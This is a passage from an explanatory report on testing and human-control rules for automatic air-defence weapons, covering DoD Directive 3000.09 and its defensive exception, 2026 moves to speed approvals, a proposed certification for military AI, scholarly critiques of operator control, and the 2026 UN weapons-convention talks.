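The Navy received its first destroyer with Baseline 10 in June 2023 but does not expect to finish operational testing until fiscal year 2028. It also plans six successive versions within the older family. Each software change could make some earlier trials invalid, and a change to the track-classification logic could invalidate most of them.

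Simulation may eventually supply the missing numbers. The Navy is developing a test bed that it expects to validate for an assessment of Baseline 10 in 2028. A simulator can run millions of engagements, but it won't cover situations its designers left out, such as the parallel approaches missing from the ACAS X model.

### Directive 3000.09

American policy on automatic fire is based on the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot, so a commander can exercise the required judgment by choosing where, when and under what conditions a weapon may fire.

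The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once someone activates it, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Phalanx in automatic mode fits this definition. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service.

An exception covers systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These systems must target objects, not people, and operators must supervise them. The department must document that a weapon qualifies, but the three officials do not have to review it. Paul Scharre, who led the group that wrote the original directive in 2012, gives aircraft as an example of a permitted target. The exception can therefore cover systems that might shoot down a friendly pilot by mistake.

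The definition of supervision requires operators to be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed. This is hardest for the systems with the strongest case for the exception. A tank crew with 0.8 seconds before a rocket arrives, for example, cannot stop the first response and can only switch the system off before the next one. Their system therefore meets the definition only if the harm from a single false engagement is acceptable.

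Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's testing requirements:

- Testing must be realistic and include opponents who adapt.
- The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator.
- After software changes, testers must check that safety features still work.
- The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its surroundings that call for new tests.

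These duties address adversaries and software updates, two of the main reasons old test results lose their value. But the directive sets no maximum rate of false engagements. It aims to reduce false engagements to "acceptable levels" while keeping the weapon effective, and it assigns a senior Pentagon official to oversee work on minimum standards of risk and reliability.

Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, points out that the 2012 version of the policy required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, whereas the newer version requires "sufficient confidence". He calls this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no number of trials can ensure that a failure will never happen. But without a stated failure rate and confidence level, "sufficient" could mean 20 failure-free trials or three million.

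The 2023 version also widened the exception. A defensive weapon no longer has to be in the same place as the people it protects, who could previously have shut it down by hand. Scharre also notes that systems defending uncrewed vehicles qualify even if the attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack. Lack of time is a weaker reason for automatic engagement in those cases, and so is the harm from a missed attack, because losing an uncrewed vehicle kills nobody aboard.

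Outsiders cannot easily check how the department applies these rules. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, covers notification of those waivers.

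### Pressure for speed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September), followed by annual reviews, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so a newer text may have replaced the 2023 version.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hurried revision could endanger American and allied forces if it compressed testing or limited human judgment (Gallego, 2026). Among the questions his office published, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether the department had considered that an enemy might deliberately cause an incident to turn a host country against American bases. Ordinary tests would not measure that danger, because the attacker would be trying to produce a false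 engagement.

The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a passage that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans could then veto an action but would not have to approve it first. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Phalanx does both in automatic mode, so the statement can be accurate only if "AI" excludes older systems that follow fixed rules. The doctrine covers targeting in general, and the article mentions no change to missile defence.

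Hegseth has also tried to speed up approval of defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes his instructions of 28 September. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon, and officials may give interim approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

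The cost rule supports part of this, because a defence that arrives late misses every threat in the meantime. Sharing test results also makes better use of scarce trials. The danger is that "the same use" may be defined too broadly. A laser that testers cleared over an empty desert range may face many more civil aircraft near El Paso, even if the laser is unchanged.

Monitoring after a weapon enters service could provide most of the missing evidence, but the Pentagon does not always plan for it. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials running ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were in early stages, and the sample is too small to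 represent the more than 300 under way.

### Certification before purchase

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed to Congress a certification for military AI. Before the Pentagon awards a contract, the developer would have to document its tests, its training data, and the system's known failure modes and suitable uses.

ARI's main concern is machine learning. Engineers can trace why the fixed rules in Aegis or Patriot produced a given result, at least in principle. A trained model can fail without warning when conditions differ from its training data. Successful trials in one region may therefore be weak evidence of how it will perform in another, so a buyer needs to know where the training data came from. Certification cannot prove a very low rate of false engagements, because few new systems will have gone through enough trials, but it could still reveal that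 a developer never tested the system near civil air traffic.

ARI also wants a human to have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but its proposal excludes time-critical defensive systems. With the response times assumed earlier, about 98% of people would react within five seconds, though many might not have time to check whether the computer was right.

That exclusion is reasonable for a gun with only seconds left to fire, but it is broad. In the time budget, five seconds is 39% of the 12.7 seconds available against the faster missile, but only 8% of the 59 seconds available against the slower one. A rule based on the time left would keep the protection when a crew has time for it.

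### Judgment at the trigger or in advance

Some scholars think the human role in air defence has already become a formality. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined accidents in detail, including the shootdowns of Flights 655 and 752 and Patriot friendly-fire incidents. They argue that designers have gradually turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors. An operator now has little to do most of the time, but in an emergency must judge a complex system's decision within seconds.

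At least 89 militaries use air-defence systems, and diplomats have mostly treated these as unproblematic because the systems work within strict limits. Bode and Watts believe that decades of this practice have made a reduced human role seem acceptable, without governments openly agreeing to it. They want international law to require that operators understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation, and are able to question the machine's decision. They also want operators to be able to abort an attack.

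The Tornado's loss supports them, because the Patriot crew had little time and no evidence against the computer's label. Friendly fire continued in Patriot tests after the reforms, which suggests that formal authority over each shot is not enough.

Flights 655 and 752 are weaker evidence for the argument. They show how badly people can judge under pressure, but not that automation had taken the decision away from them. Studying accidents also cannot show how often operators prevented one.

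Defenders of the American position can reply that a person has more time to think before an attack than during it. An officer writing a doctrine statement can consult colleagues, check the airline timetable and run the rule against recorded traffic, none of which is possible in three seconds. Requiring that an operator be able to question the machine on every shot would rule out a tank's automatic protection and probably Phalanx's automatic mode, and more soldiers and sailors would die from missed threats.

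Bode and Watts regard control at the moment of use as decisive, and deciding in advance does have a serious weakness. The officer who makes the decision cannot know what will be in the sky when the system fires, and others may not know or remember which mode is in force, as happened before Patriot destroyed the F/A-18.

The two positions are closer if Bode and Watts's conditions also apply to whoever chooses the settings. That officer would have to understand how the system can fail, estimate how many friendly aircraft will be nearby and test the settings before using them. The permission to fire automatically could also lapse after a few hours unless somebody renewed it, so that settings meant for a mass attack did not stay in force after the attack ended. This would not satisfy those who want a human decision about each target, but it would let an inspector check the judgments made in advance.

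### The UN talks after the 2026 Review Conference

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report sets out elements for an international instrument but leaves open whether it would be legally binding.

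The treaty's members then held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that they agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty. The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

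More than 100 states wanted a treaty, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site citing The Guardian. Russia obstructed stricter limits and the United States did not support binding rules. Because the convention works by consensus, a few objections were enough to block the mandate.

The conference did not settle what should happen to defensive systems. Campaigners' definition of autonomous weapons would include many of them. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes these weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor data rather than human input, as Phalanx does in automatic mode. But the organisation and its partners want to ban only some of these weapons and regulate the rest.

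According to A News, the International Committee of the Red Cross also proposes two levels of control, prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricting others. A gun that fires at missiles under fixed rules would probably be restricted. A battery that fires at aircraft in automatic mode is harder to classify, because it targets a machine but may kill the people inside. If the battery's software learned its rules from data, states would also have to decide how much testing is enough to consider it predictable.
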